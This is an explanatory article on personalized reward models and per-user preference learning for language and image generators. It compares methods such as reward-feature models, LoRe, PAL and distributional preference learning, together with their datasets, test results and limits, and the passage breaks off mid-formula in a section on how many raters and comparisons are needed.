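# Personalized reward models and per-user preference learning for language and image generation models

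## Why one reward model does not fit every user

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated picture, and returns a number meant to reflect how much people prefer that output. Developers use these numbers to train language and image generators and to choose the best of several candidate outputs. The usual reward model is uniform, meaning that it learns from the pooled choices of many people and gives an output the same score for every user. A personalized reward model also considers who the user is, so the same answer can score high for a reader who wants detail and low for one who wants brevity. Personalization is worth the added complexity only where people disagree in a stable way. How much worse a uniform model performs in those cases depends on how its training handles the disagreement.

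### From choices to a reward

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, developers collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. They ask for choices instead of marks out of ten because, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, choices are often easier to collect and more reliable. Second, they fit a reward model to the comparisons. Third, the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the generator towards outputs that score well. The reward model stands in for the raters in this last step, so the generator can't learn anything about them that the reward model did not capture.

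The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952, connects the choices with the numbers. It assumes that the chance of preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the log-loss, averaged over all comparisons:

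loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. A rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.31 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.73). A rater who picks B adds 1.31, and training on that choice moves the two rewards closer together. The loss depends only on the gap, so rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

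### What pooling does to disagreement

The formula allows for noisy raters but assigns each output only one reward. If 51 out of 100 raters choose A, the loss is smallest when σ gives 0.51, which means a gap of 0.04 between the rewards. The gap would be the same whether 51 raters firmly want A and 49 firmly want B, or everyone is close to indifferent. These two groups look the same in pooled data, even though the choice of answer matters far more to everyone in the first.

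*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that ignores who is asking can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

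The problem is equivalent to a game in which a player guesses which of two answers a user prefers. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers the first answer, and let E denote the average over users. A player who doesn't know the user does best by choosing the answer with the higher average probability of being preferred, and is right with probability max(E z, 1 − E z). A player who knows each user's z can choose the answer that user is more likely to prefer, and is right with probability E max(z, 1 − z). This is never lower than max(E z, 1 − E z), because a player who knows z can still make the same choice for every user.

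How much personalization helps depends on how users disagree. If opinions are firm, so that z is 1 for 51% of users and 0 for the rest, knowing the user raises the success rate from 0.51 to 1. If people waver, so that z is 0.8 for the 51% and 0.2 for the others, the rate rises from 0.506 to at most 0.8. Knowing the user doesn't raise the rate when all users lean the same way, however strongly, as when every user has a z of 0.51. Personalization can then do harm because, as Barreto and colleagues show, a model that distinguishes between users may need more training examples to reach the same accuracy.

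Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, observes that one person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. The paper gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. If three such 60/40 splits were independent, only about 22% of users would be in the majority on all three.

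Real users do seem to differ in their preferences, but it is hard to tell by how much. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, and ranked the chatbots separately for each person. When they used Elo, a rating method from chess, the personal rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with the pooled ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With Bradley-Terry scores, the correlation was 0.04. They conclude that pooled rankings fail most users, but the votes are too few to support that. Twenty chatbots make 190 possible pairs, while the average person in the sample had submitted 59 different queries, and rankings fitted to so few votes would vary widely even if everyone had the same taste. Both methods also used the same votes, so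 differences in taste cannot explain the drop from 0.43 to 0.04. The Elo figure is the safer of the two, but it still reflects chance as well as taste.

### Pooled training as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output wins when raters compare it with the others. When raters' choices are pooled over three or more outputs, this ranking can differ from the majority's.

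The Borda count is also a voting rule that gives candidates points by rank, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes. With three candidates, a voter's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60 raters | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40 raters | 0 | 80 | 40 |
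| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the same 60 prefer A to C, and all 100 prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every rival head-to-head, but Borda voting picks B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the risk of passing over a Condorcet winner among the known failures of Borda voting. Bradley-Terry training also ranks B first on these figures. With A's reward fixed at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.3 and C about −1.2, so the fitted model predicts that 42% of raters choose A over B, when 60% do. B's reward is so high because all 100 raters prefer it to C.

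B is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but a system that models each user's preferences doesn't need to compromise here. It can give A to the 60 and B to the 40, so everyone gets their favourite.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to assign any reward to any output. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. How developers collect the labels also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF follows pairwise majorities and so finds the Condorcet winner where one exists. In both cases, the outcome is one ranking for all users.

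Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers one output to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Because their choices outnumber the rest, training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of advice they depend on. Better use of the same data cannot fully fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons with hidden context do not always contain enough information to recover the average benefit. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution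 for every output. Pooling goes wrong when the disagreement is systematic, as it is between rich and poor students.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single reward for an output with a range of possible rewards. In one version the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output, and the chance that A beats B becomes

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

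where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s marks an output on which raters' judgments diverge. In another version the model spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public collection of comparisons in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The model wasn't told which was which. The share of variation in reward that the outputs could explain was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for one trained on both, so the method did detect the hidden disagreement. The researchers also looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. The version with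 a fixed list of values did so in 32.1% of cases, but in only 13.4% when they judged each answer by the low end of its predicted reward range.

Distributional preference learning shows where raters disagree, so a developer can avoid those cases. It does not show which answer a given person wants, and Poddar and colleagues take this limitation as the starting point for their method. Learning what each person wants requires training data that links each choice to the person who made it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed group of raters do not, on their own, reveal what types of rater the group contains.

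### Known raters and unseen users

The only extra information Barreto and colleagues ask for is a label on each comparison showing which rater made it, and the label need not reveal who the rater is. With these labels, researchers can train a model for two tasks. The first is predicting new choices by raters whose earlier choices were in the training data, which Barreto and colleagues call intra-user generalization. The second is predicting the choices of people who contributed nothing to the training data, which they call inter-user generalization. Other researchers call the two groups seen and unseen users.

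Unseen users matter more in practice, because the raters behind a commercial chatbot are a tiny fraction of the people who use it. They are also harder to serve, because the model must fit its user-specific part to a few comparisons from each new person while the shared part stays fixed. This step is called adaptation. A method can do well on seen users and still have no good way to adapt to unseen ones, so careful studies report results for the two groups separately, as *PerSPL* (2026) does. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025), for instance, tests the model on 10 new pairs from each seen user. For each of 100 unseen users, it gives the model 8 or 16 comparisons and then tests it on 50 more.

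Many of these methods use a user embedding, a vector that represents one user inside the model. Some learn a separate vector for each rater, so an unseen user has no vector until one is fitted. Others compute the vector from the user's past choices.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces how many numbers must be trained to fine-tune a large model. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices for each one, whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) consider even that too much to store for every user, which is a reason to share the added matrices among users and keep only a short vector for each person.

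### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers need many choices from each person to train and test personalized reward models, and Poddar and colleagues say that realistic datasets of this kind do not exist at scale. Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulated users, and its value depends on who or what made the judgments.

In UltraFeedback-P (UF-P), Poddar and colleagues simulate users from a language model's scores. The scores come from *UltraFeedback*, for which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 prompts, had four language models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each simulated user is assigned one quality and always prefers the answer with the higher score on it. UF-P-2 has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4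 has one for each of the four qualities.

They then removed the pairs that did not distinguish between users. In UF-P-2, they dropped every pair on which the two users agreed or had no preference, leaving about 4,000 pairs per user. In UF-P-4, they dropped the pairs on which all four users agreed and, for each user, the pairs whose two responses that user scored equally, leaving about 7,500.

This filtering affects every result on UF-P. In UF-P-2, it leaves only pairs on which the two users disagree, so a uniform model is right about one user and wrong about the other on every pair and must score 50%. The filtering also makes personalization look easier than it is with real people, who do not fall into two types. Because the two users in UF-P-2 always disagree and never make mistakes, a single choice is in principle enough to identify which of them is answering.

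Choi and colleagues built a later version that is closer to ordinary use. It has 10,000 simulated users, split evenly among the two or four types, who each give 8 or 16 comparisons, and it keeps the pairs on which the types agree. On the two-type version, a uniform model built on a small language model scored 61.8% overall. It scored 74.5% on common pairs, where both types make the same choice, and 49.9% on controversial pairs, where they differ. The original UF-P-2 and the later version have nearly the same name, but an accuracy of 62% is a strong result on the original and no better than a uniform model's on the later one.

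PersonalLLM simulates users by combining the scores of reward models. Zollo and colleagues drew 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing collections and obtained eight answers to each from strong 2024 language models, so that the answers would differ more in character than in quality. Ten publicly available reward models then scored every answer. Each simulated user is a random set of weights over the ten models, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores. One setting of the random draw controls how varied the users are, from each user nearly matching a single reward model to all users sharing the same average of the ten.

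PersonalLLM's simulated users differ from each other far more than users simulated by the common method of asking a model to judge as a particular person would, such as a retired teacher. A majority of PersonalLLM users preferred the same answer for only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% when using the common method. Researchers can also generate as many users as they like. *PAFO* (2026) uses 100, each with 20 samples.

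But the ten reward models learned from choices pooled across people, so each simulated user is a weighted sum of average preferences. Barreto and colleagues make the same observation about the training of the reward models in their own tests. Simulating users this way also favors methods that assume preferences are weighted sums, including the reward-feature model. Zollo and colleagues offer the collection for testing methods and do not claim that its simulated users closely resemble people.

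*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, had with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and values. In each conversation, they wrote an opening message, received up to four answers from different models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the model they rated highest. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the participant's survey answers, and the ratings convert easily into comparisons. On average, each participant rated about 45 answers.

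One reward model might serve everyone for qualities that users agree are important. Participants in the survey largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important in a language model, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it is for a model to reflect their own values varied widely around an average of 54.

PRISM also has limits. All participants spoke English, and white, Western and educated people were overrepresented. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so we can't learn much from the ratings about who likes long answers. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two of them seldom judged the same pair of answers. Researchers therefore have to infer disagreement from ratings of different conversations, whereas they can list the controversial pairs in UF-P exactly.

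## Shared reward features with personal weights

The average PRISM participant rated about 45 answers, far too few to train a separate reward model for each person. Pooling their ratings helps if people who disagree about an answer still react to the same properties of it. For example, length can matter both to a reader who likes long answers and to one who dislikes them. A model can then learn the properties from everyone's choices, and learn from each person only how much each property counts for or against an answer. Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this design a reward-feature model. Two other groups proposed nearly the same architecture in 2025, under the names LoRe and PReF.

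### Features, weights and a worked example

The model turns a prompt x and an output y into a list of d reward features, φ(x, y), which are numbers that are the same for every user. Each user h has a list of d personal weights, w_h, one for each feature. The reward is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of each feature times the user's weight for it.

r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩

A positive weight means the user likes the feature, a negative weight means the user dislikes it, and a weight near zero means it makes little difference to that user.

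Suppose there are two features, with values (2, 1) for the first output and (1, 3) for the second. User A cares only about the first feature and user B only about the second. The last column below shows the result of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the gap between the two rewards.

| | Weights | Reward of first output | Reward of second output | Chance of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
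| User A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| User B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Averaged weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.38 |

The averaged weights predict a mild preference for the second output. This is wrong for A, who usually picks the first, and too weak for B, who picks the second almost nine times in ten.

### Training and adaptation

A neural network computes the features. Barreto and colleagues used Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model, and replaced its final layer with one that outputs d numbers. Training adjusts the network and the weights of all raters at the same time, to minimize this loss over all comparisons:

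loss = −log σ(⟨φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected), w_h⟩)

Here h is the rater who made the choice, which is why each comparison needs a rater label. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out σ, but without it the logarithm would be undefined whenever the model predicts the wrong choice.)

The network learns the features from raters' choices, so nobody has to define them in advance and raters don't have to explain their choices. If some raters consistently choose long answers and others short ones, the network can lower the loss by using one feature to represent length, with positive weights for the first group and negative weights for the second. A uniform model gains little from this feature when the groups are equally large, because length doesn't predict the pooled choices.

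For a new user, the network stays frozen and only that user's weights change. Each comparison becomes a list of differences between the two outputs' features. In the example above, a user who picks the first output contributes the difference (1, −2), which raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second. Finding the weights that best explain the user's choices is logistic regression. This problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. It can get stuck when the network is first trained, because the features and weights change together.

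A few comparisons may not determine a user's weights, even though the fitting problem is convex. With 32 features and 10 comparisons, many different sets of weights will usually predict every choice correctly, and scaling up any of these sets always improves the fit a little more. The user's final weights then depend on where the search starts and when it stops, or on a penalty for large weights. Barreto and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of gradient steps.

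### Tests on simulated users

To control how much users disagree, Barreto and colleagues invented users who care about 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length, the share of adverbs, the share of vowels, and the share of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each property, which gives 8,192 possible users, and always chooses the answer with the higher total score across the properties. The model had to learn its own features from these choices, without access to the 13 properties.

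In the standard setup, 60 simulated raters judged 60,829 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, and each rater had a 70% chance of liking any given property. The researchers then drew 500 new users in the same way, adapted the model to each, and measured how often it predicted their choices on a separate test set of 985 pairs. With 32 features, accuracy varied with the number of comparisons each new user provided, as follows.

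| Comparisons per new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

The uniform model scored 62.6% without any comparisons from new users. Personalization did worse than this for users who gave five or fewer comparisons, and clearly better for those who gave ten. A system could avoid the early disadvantage by starting each new user with the average of the raters' weights.

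Accuracy on new users rose with the number of raters in training, consistent with a bound that Barreto and colleagues prove on the model's error. The uniform model's accuracy fell as the chance of a user liking each property approached 50%, where users differ most, while the reward-feature model lost almost no accuracy as long as it had at least 32 features. The reward-feature model also did better than the uniform model when the training raters disagreed with one another either more or less than the new users did.

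These results show that the method can recover preferences that are weighted sums. The simulated users were designed to fit the model's central assumption and never make mistakes, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the method would predict real people's preferences.

Barreto and colleagues also tried to personalize without features trained for the purpose. They froze all but the last layer of the finished uniform model and fitted a separate last layer to each new user's 10 comparisons. This scored 62.9%, no better than the uniform model. They conclude that features learned without rater labels do not capture how users differ. But the test also required fitting 1,024 weights instead of 32 from only 10 comparisons, so the result may owe as much to the number of weights as to the quality of the features. Another variant, which relearned several shared layers along with the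 new users' weights, did worse than the uniform model. Its accuracy with 10 comparisons was 55% with three such layers and 52% with five. The researchers suspected that 10 comparisons were too few for so many parameters, but 100 comparisons raised accuracy only to 57% and 56%.

Two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed near chance when the researchers put a user's 10 earlier choices in the prompt and asked them to judge a new pair. This is weak evidence against prompting, because the instructions told the models to "act as an impartial judge" and be as objective as possible, not to predict the user's choice. The simulated tastes, such as a liking for vowels, were also unrelated to quality as a language model would judge it. With a simulated user who always preferred the more helpful answer, Gemini scored 63% without examples and 62% with ten, so it was making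 its own judgment in both cases.

A further test simulated each user with a publicly available reward model instead of the 13 properties, using eight models for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. Barreto and colleagues removed the pairs on which at most two models disagreed with the majority, trained on the preferences of all but one model, and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or beat both the uniform model and the version with a refitted last layer. This result is more informative about the method than the first test because these users were not designed as weighted sums of 13 properties, although each round had only seven or nine users to train on.

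Better predictions also led to better answers. Two larger Gemma models each wrote 20 answers to every test prompt, and the researchers used best-of-N, which keeps the highest-reward answer out of N, with N up to 40. The simulated users preferred the adapted model's pick to the uniform model's more often than the reverse, and the adapted model won more often as N grew. The answers came from different models than the training data did, so the learned features carried over to text from new generators. On UF-P-4, which uses the same four simulated users for training and testing, the model scored 61.6%, about the same as the 61.5% of variational preference learning, a method that infers a hidden vector for each user.

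### Preferences as a table with missing entries

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reach the same formula from recommender systems. Picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each output, and that user's reward for that output in each cell. Most cells are empty because nobody judges more than a few outputs. Recommender systems fill the gaps by assuming that the table P is the product of two much smaller ones:

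P = W R

R holds each output's scores on B basic patterns of taste, and W holds each user's weights on those patterns. Multiplying W by R gives a low-rank table of each user's reward for each output. With 1,000 users, 10,000 outputs and five patterns, the model needs 55,000 numbers to fill the table's 10 million cells.

A table cannot have a column for every text that a language model might write, so LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) replaces R with a network that computes B basic rewards for any prompt and output. These do the same job as reward features. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues froze an existing reward model and trained only a linear map from its 4,096 internal numbers to the B basic rewards. Their loss averages over each user's comparisons first, so that users with many comparisons do not dominate.

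LoRe differs from the DeepMind model mainly in requiring each user's weights to lie on a simplex, meaning that none is negative and they add up to 1. Each user is thus a blend of B basic tastes. In the two-feature example, every possible blend gives a probability between 0.12 and 0.73 of preferring the first output. A user with weights (1, −1), who likes the first feature and dislikes the second, would prefer the first output with probability 0.95. LoRe can represent that user only by learning an extra feature that is high when the second feature is low. The simplex also fixes the size of the weights, so the model cannot represent one user choosing more consistently than another with the same tastes, but the constraint leaves less room to overfit a handful of choices.

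Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, PRISM and TL;DR, a collection in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. For PersonalLLM, they simulated 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users with nine each. Each comparison paired a user's favorite answer to a prompt with their least favorite, which made the pairs easy and the scores high. In TL;DR, they trained on 20 workers and adapted to 20 others with 50 comparisons each. PRISM was the hardest test, with 643 people in each group and an average of fewer than four comparisons per person.

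LoRe beat every other method in these tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) later compared LoRe with its own method on the same three collections, and LoRe's advantage mostly disappeared. The table gives accuracy on unseen users in both studies.

| | Uniform model, original | LoRe, original | Uniform model, re-run | LoRe, re-run |
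|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen worker | 60.0% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen worker | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |

The two studies used different setups. Bose and colleagues built on a strong reward model that scored 76% on the PersonalLLM users before any further training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller language model that started at 59%. LoRe may need a good starting point, or it may gain less when the whole network can learn. Each team's own method ranks first in its paper. Both studies found a gain on TL;DR, though it was small in the re-run. The re-run did not reproduce the ten-point gain on PRISM. A gain that large would be surprising from fewer than four comparisons per person, since the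 DeepMind model needed more than five from simulated users who never made mistakes.

LoRe's original results are relevant to the DeepMind finding about features learned without rater labels. LoRe uses an ordinary uniform reward model as its frozen network, and a linear map on top was enough to separate the PersonalLLM users, so the network already contained the information about how users differ. Finding the few directions that matter seems to require comparisons from many labeled raters. After that, only a few weights have to be fitted for each new user.

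### Preferring the middle

If length is the only feature, a weighted sum always ranks either the longest or the shortest answer first, but many people want something in between. The ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, can represent that preference. It places every output and every user in the same space, and each user prefers the outputs closest to their own point. For a user whose ideal length is 2, answers of length 1, 2 and 3 lie at distances 1, 0 and 1, so the answer of length 2 ranks first.

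*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reward models. A small network f maps each prompt and output into the space, and the reward increases as the squared distance to the user's point decreases. To avoid learning every point from scratch, PAL learns K prototype points shared by all users and represents each user as a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants brevity in one conversation and detail in another. For a new user, PAL starts from the average weights and learns only that user's weights.

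Distances look very different from weighted sums, but the two are closely related. Let u be the user's point in the space. Then

−‖f(x, y) − u‖² = 2⟨f(x, y), u⟩ − ‖f(x, y)‖² − ‖u‖²

The last term is the same for every output, so it cancels whenever the model compares two of them. The rest is a weighted sum of the features in f and ‖f‖², whose weight is −1 for every user. An ideal point model is therefore a reward-feature model with one extra feature. A flexible network could also learn a feature such as "close to medium length" by itself, whereas PAL builds this shape into the model. This makes adaptation harder in PAL's first version, where the prototype blend passes through the network f before the model measures distance, so fitting the blend to a new user is no longer a convex problem. The version with prompt-dependent points avoids this, and Bose and colleagues show that it is a special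 case of their formula. Both versions can only represent users who fall between the prototypes.

PAL worked well on data where Chen and colleagues had built in the disagreement themselves. They simulated users who each had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and accuracy approached 100% once the model had as many prototypes as interests. Another test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real people's choices between generated images. They added color filters to the images to create two groups with opposite color preferences. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for a uniform model.

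On unaltered human choices, extra prototypes made hardly any difference. Accuracy on TL;DR was 59.3% with one prototype, which amounts to a uniform model, and 59.7% with five. On the original Pick-a-Pic images, PAL reached 70.0% accuracy on pairs that neither model was trained on, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a leading uniform reward model for images. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL could also outdo the best existing models with a single prototype, so personalization does not explain the gain. They attribute the lack of benefit from personalization to how the data were collected, which left few differences between users for a model to learn. Pick-a-Pic gave its raters a rubric for judging images, and users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that different users had judged. The collectors of TL;DR kept only workers whose choices agreed well enough with the collectors'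 own.

### Sharing inside the network

All the models so far give everyone the same features. If two people mean different things by a "clear" answer, no choice of weights on one clarity feature will serve both. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, let the network itself vary from person to person. They use LoRA, but of the two thin matrices that it trains, one is common to all users and the other is personal:

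ΔΘ_i = B W_i

Here ΔΘ_i is the change to the network for user i. The shared matrix B fixes the directions in which the network can change, and the personal matrix W_i sets how it changes along them.

This is more flexible than a list of 32 weights and needs far more data. With the matrix sizes from the earlier LoRA example, each W_i holds about 33,000 numbers, half as many as if each user had both thin matrices to themselves. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed from each user, for an error of ε, grows in proportion to

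(d₁k / N + d₂k) / ε

where d₁ and d₂ are the height and width of the large matrix, k is the width of the thin ones and N is the number of users. The first part is the cost of learning B, which all users split between them, so it shrinks as more people join. The second part is the cost of learning one person's W_i, which nobody else can help to pay. If people differ in more than k directions, an error remains that more comparisons per person do not remove.

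Liu and colleagues took the five TL;DR workers with the most comparisons and trained on 5,373 comparisons from each. With the language model Llama-3 8B, their best version correctly predicted 74.65% of choices, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These gains are small given the thousands of choices from each worker, and the experiment did not include unseen users. The method suits a service with a few heavy users better than one that must learn from ten choices from each user.

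### When the weights are uncertain

Reward-feature models, LoRe and PAL all give each user one exact set of weights, whether it is based on three comparisons or three hundred. Lee and colleagues, who also re-ran LoRe, propose variational reward factorization, which estimates how uncertain the weights are. It replaces weight fitting with four steps.

1. A network reads each of the user's comparisons and turns it into a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over a space of tastes. The center is a guess at the user's taste and the width shows how vague the guess is.
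2. The model multiplies these curves together. The result is one curve for the user, in which precise guesses count for more than vague ones.
3. The model measures how far this curve is from each of K learned curves, one for each reward feature. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which here compares both the centers and the widths.
4. The closer a learned curve is, the more weight the user gets on its feature. The weights are positive and add up to 1, as in LoRe.

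The method then moves its predictions towards 50% when the user's features point in different directions. Let Δφ_k be the difference between the two outputs on feature k. The personal weights give these differences a mean μ and a variance s², and the predicted chance is

σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

In the two-feature example, the differences are 1 and −2. A user with weights (0.5, 0.5) has μ = −0.5 and s² = 2.25, and including s² raises the predicted chance of preferring the first output from 0.38 to 0.41. If the user is equally likely to be A or B, this is close to the correct value of 0.43, the average of 0.73 and 0.12.

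It is wrong for a person who truly values both features equally, for whom 0.38 is correct. The variance s² depends only on the weights and the two outputs, so it is the same whether the person has a settled mixture of tastes or the model lacks information about them. Similarly, in the second step, multiplying bell curves makes the result narrower with each comparison, even if the comparisons contradict each other.

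Even so, the method did best in Lee and colleagues' tests. On the most varied PersonalLLM users, it correctly predicted 95.1% of unseen users' choices, against 90.5% for the uniform model. On TL;DR and PRISM it reached about 62%, against about 60%. Its probabilities were also more reliable on PRISM, where the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the uniform model. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen worker, the gap was slightly larger than the uniform model's. Lee and colleagues compared these gaps only with the uniform model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from tracking uncertainty and how much from personalization.

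Replacing the softened formula with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy on PersonalLLM from 95.3% to 92.6%, averaged over seen and unseen users. Once the language model had read the comparisons, computing a new user's weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PAL and PReF. The method is faster at this step because it doesn't need to fit anything.

### What a weighted sum buys and costs

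A weighted sum keeps the personal part of the model small. A service could store each user's preferences as 32 weights and refit them after each new choice without changing the network. Developers can add features, such as a factuality score, alongside the learned ones. Existing methods that steer a generator towards any given mix of rewards can also use the weights directly. Barreto and colleagues consider this perhaps the main argument for the design.

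However, the shared features have to capture everything that any user might care about. Suppose someone wants detail in answers about medicine but brevity elsewhere. A single feature for detail cannot express this preference. The network needs a separate feature for medical detail, and it will learn one only if enough raters share the preference. Barreto and colleagues describe a trade-off in which adaptation is simple but training is harder.

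Developers also have to choose d, the number of features. If there are too few, people with different tastes end up with similar weights, but a model with too many can fit each rater with features of their own and become a set of separate reward models that are useless for anyone new. More features also mean more weights to fit for each new user. Chen and colleagues found that PAL models with more prototypes needed more comparisons from each unseen user. The right number depends on how many independent ways people differ, which nobody knows in advance, so developers have to try several values and test each on users left out of training.

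Barreto and colleagues expect the linear form to make the model easier to interpret, but the data do not determine the individual features, so reading them as the reasons behind people's choices is risky. In the two-feature example, replacing the features with their sum and difference changes the outputs' feature values from (2, 1) and (1, 3) to (3, 1) and (4, −2). If user A's weights become (0.5, 0.5) and user B's become (0.5, −0.5), every reward stays the same. If the old features stood for detail and warmth, the new ones stand for "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth", and no set of choices can show which pair is the real one. The same is true of any reversible linear change to the features, such as a rotation, as long as the weights change to match.

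The choices can determine only the space that the features span, meaning the full range of rewards that some set of weights can produce. Accordingly, the proof by Liu and colleagues bounds the error in the space spanned by the shared matrix, not in its separate columns. Simplex weights rule out most rotations of the features, because those rotations would make some weights negative. The features still aren't uniquely determined, since a wider set of basic tastes can usually produce the same users as blends.

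Lee and colleagues describe their learned tastes as styles such as conciseness or formality, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the preferences of four PRISM users among eight such styles. A second training run might not find the same tastes, even though they can be named. Barreto and colleagues measured how well their model predicts choices, but not whether any learned feature matches one of the 13 properties those choices were based on. It is safer to describe a user by the outputs the model scores higher for that person than for others, because those scores stay the same however the features rotate.

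## How many people, how many comparisons and which questions

A reward-feature model needs comparisons from raters during training and a few more from each new user. Every comparison takes someone's time, so developers must decide how many raters to recruit, how many comparisons to ask each one for, and which pairs of outputs to show a new user.

### Many raters or many comparisons

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's training loss can stray from its true loss. The training loss is the average over the recorded comparisons. The true loss is the average over all comparisons that anyone in the population might make, including people who never served as raters. Both lie between 0 and 1, because the researchers cap and rescale the logarithm. Suppose that m raters, drawn at random, make n comparisons each. For any one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap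 between the two losses is at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

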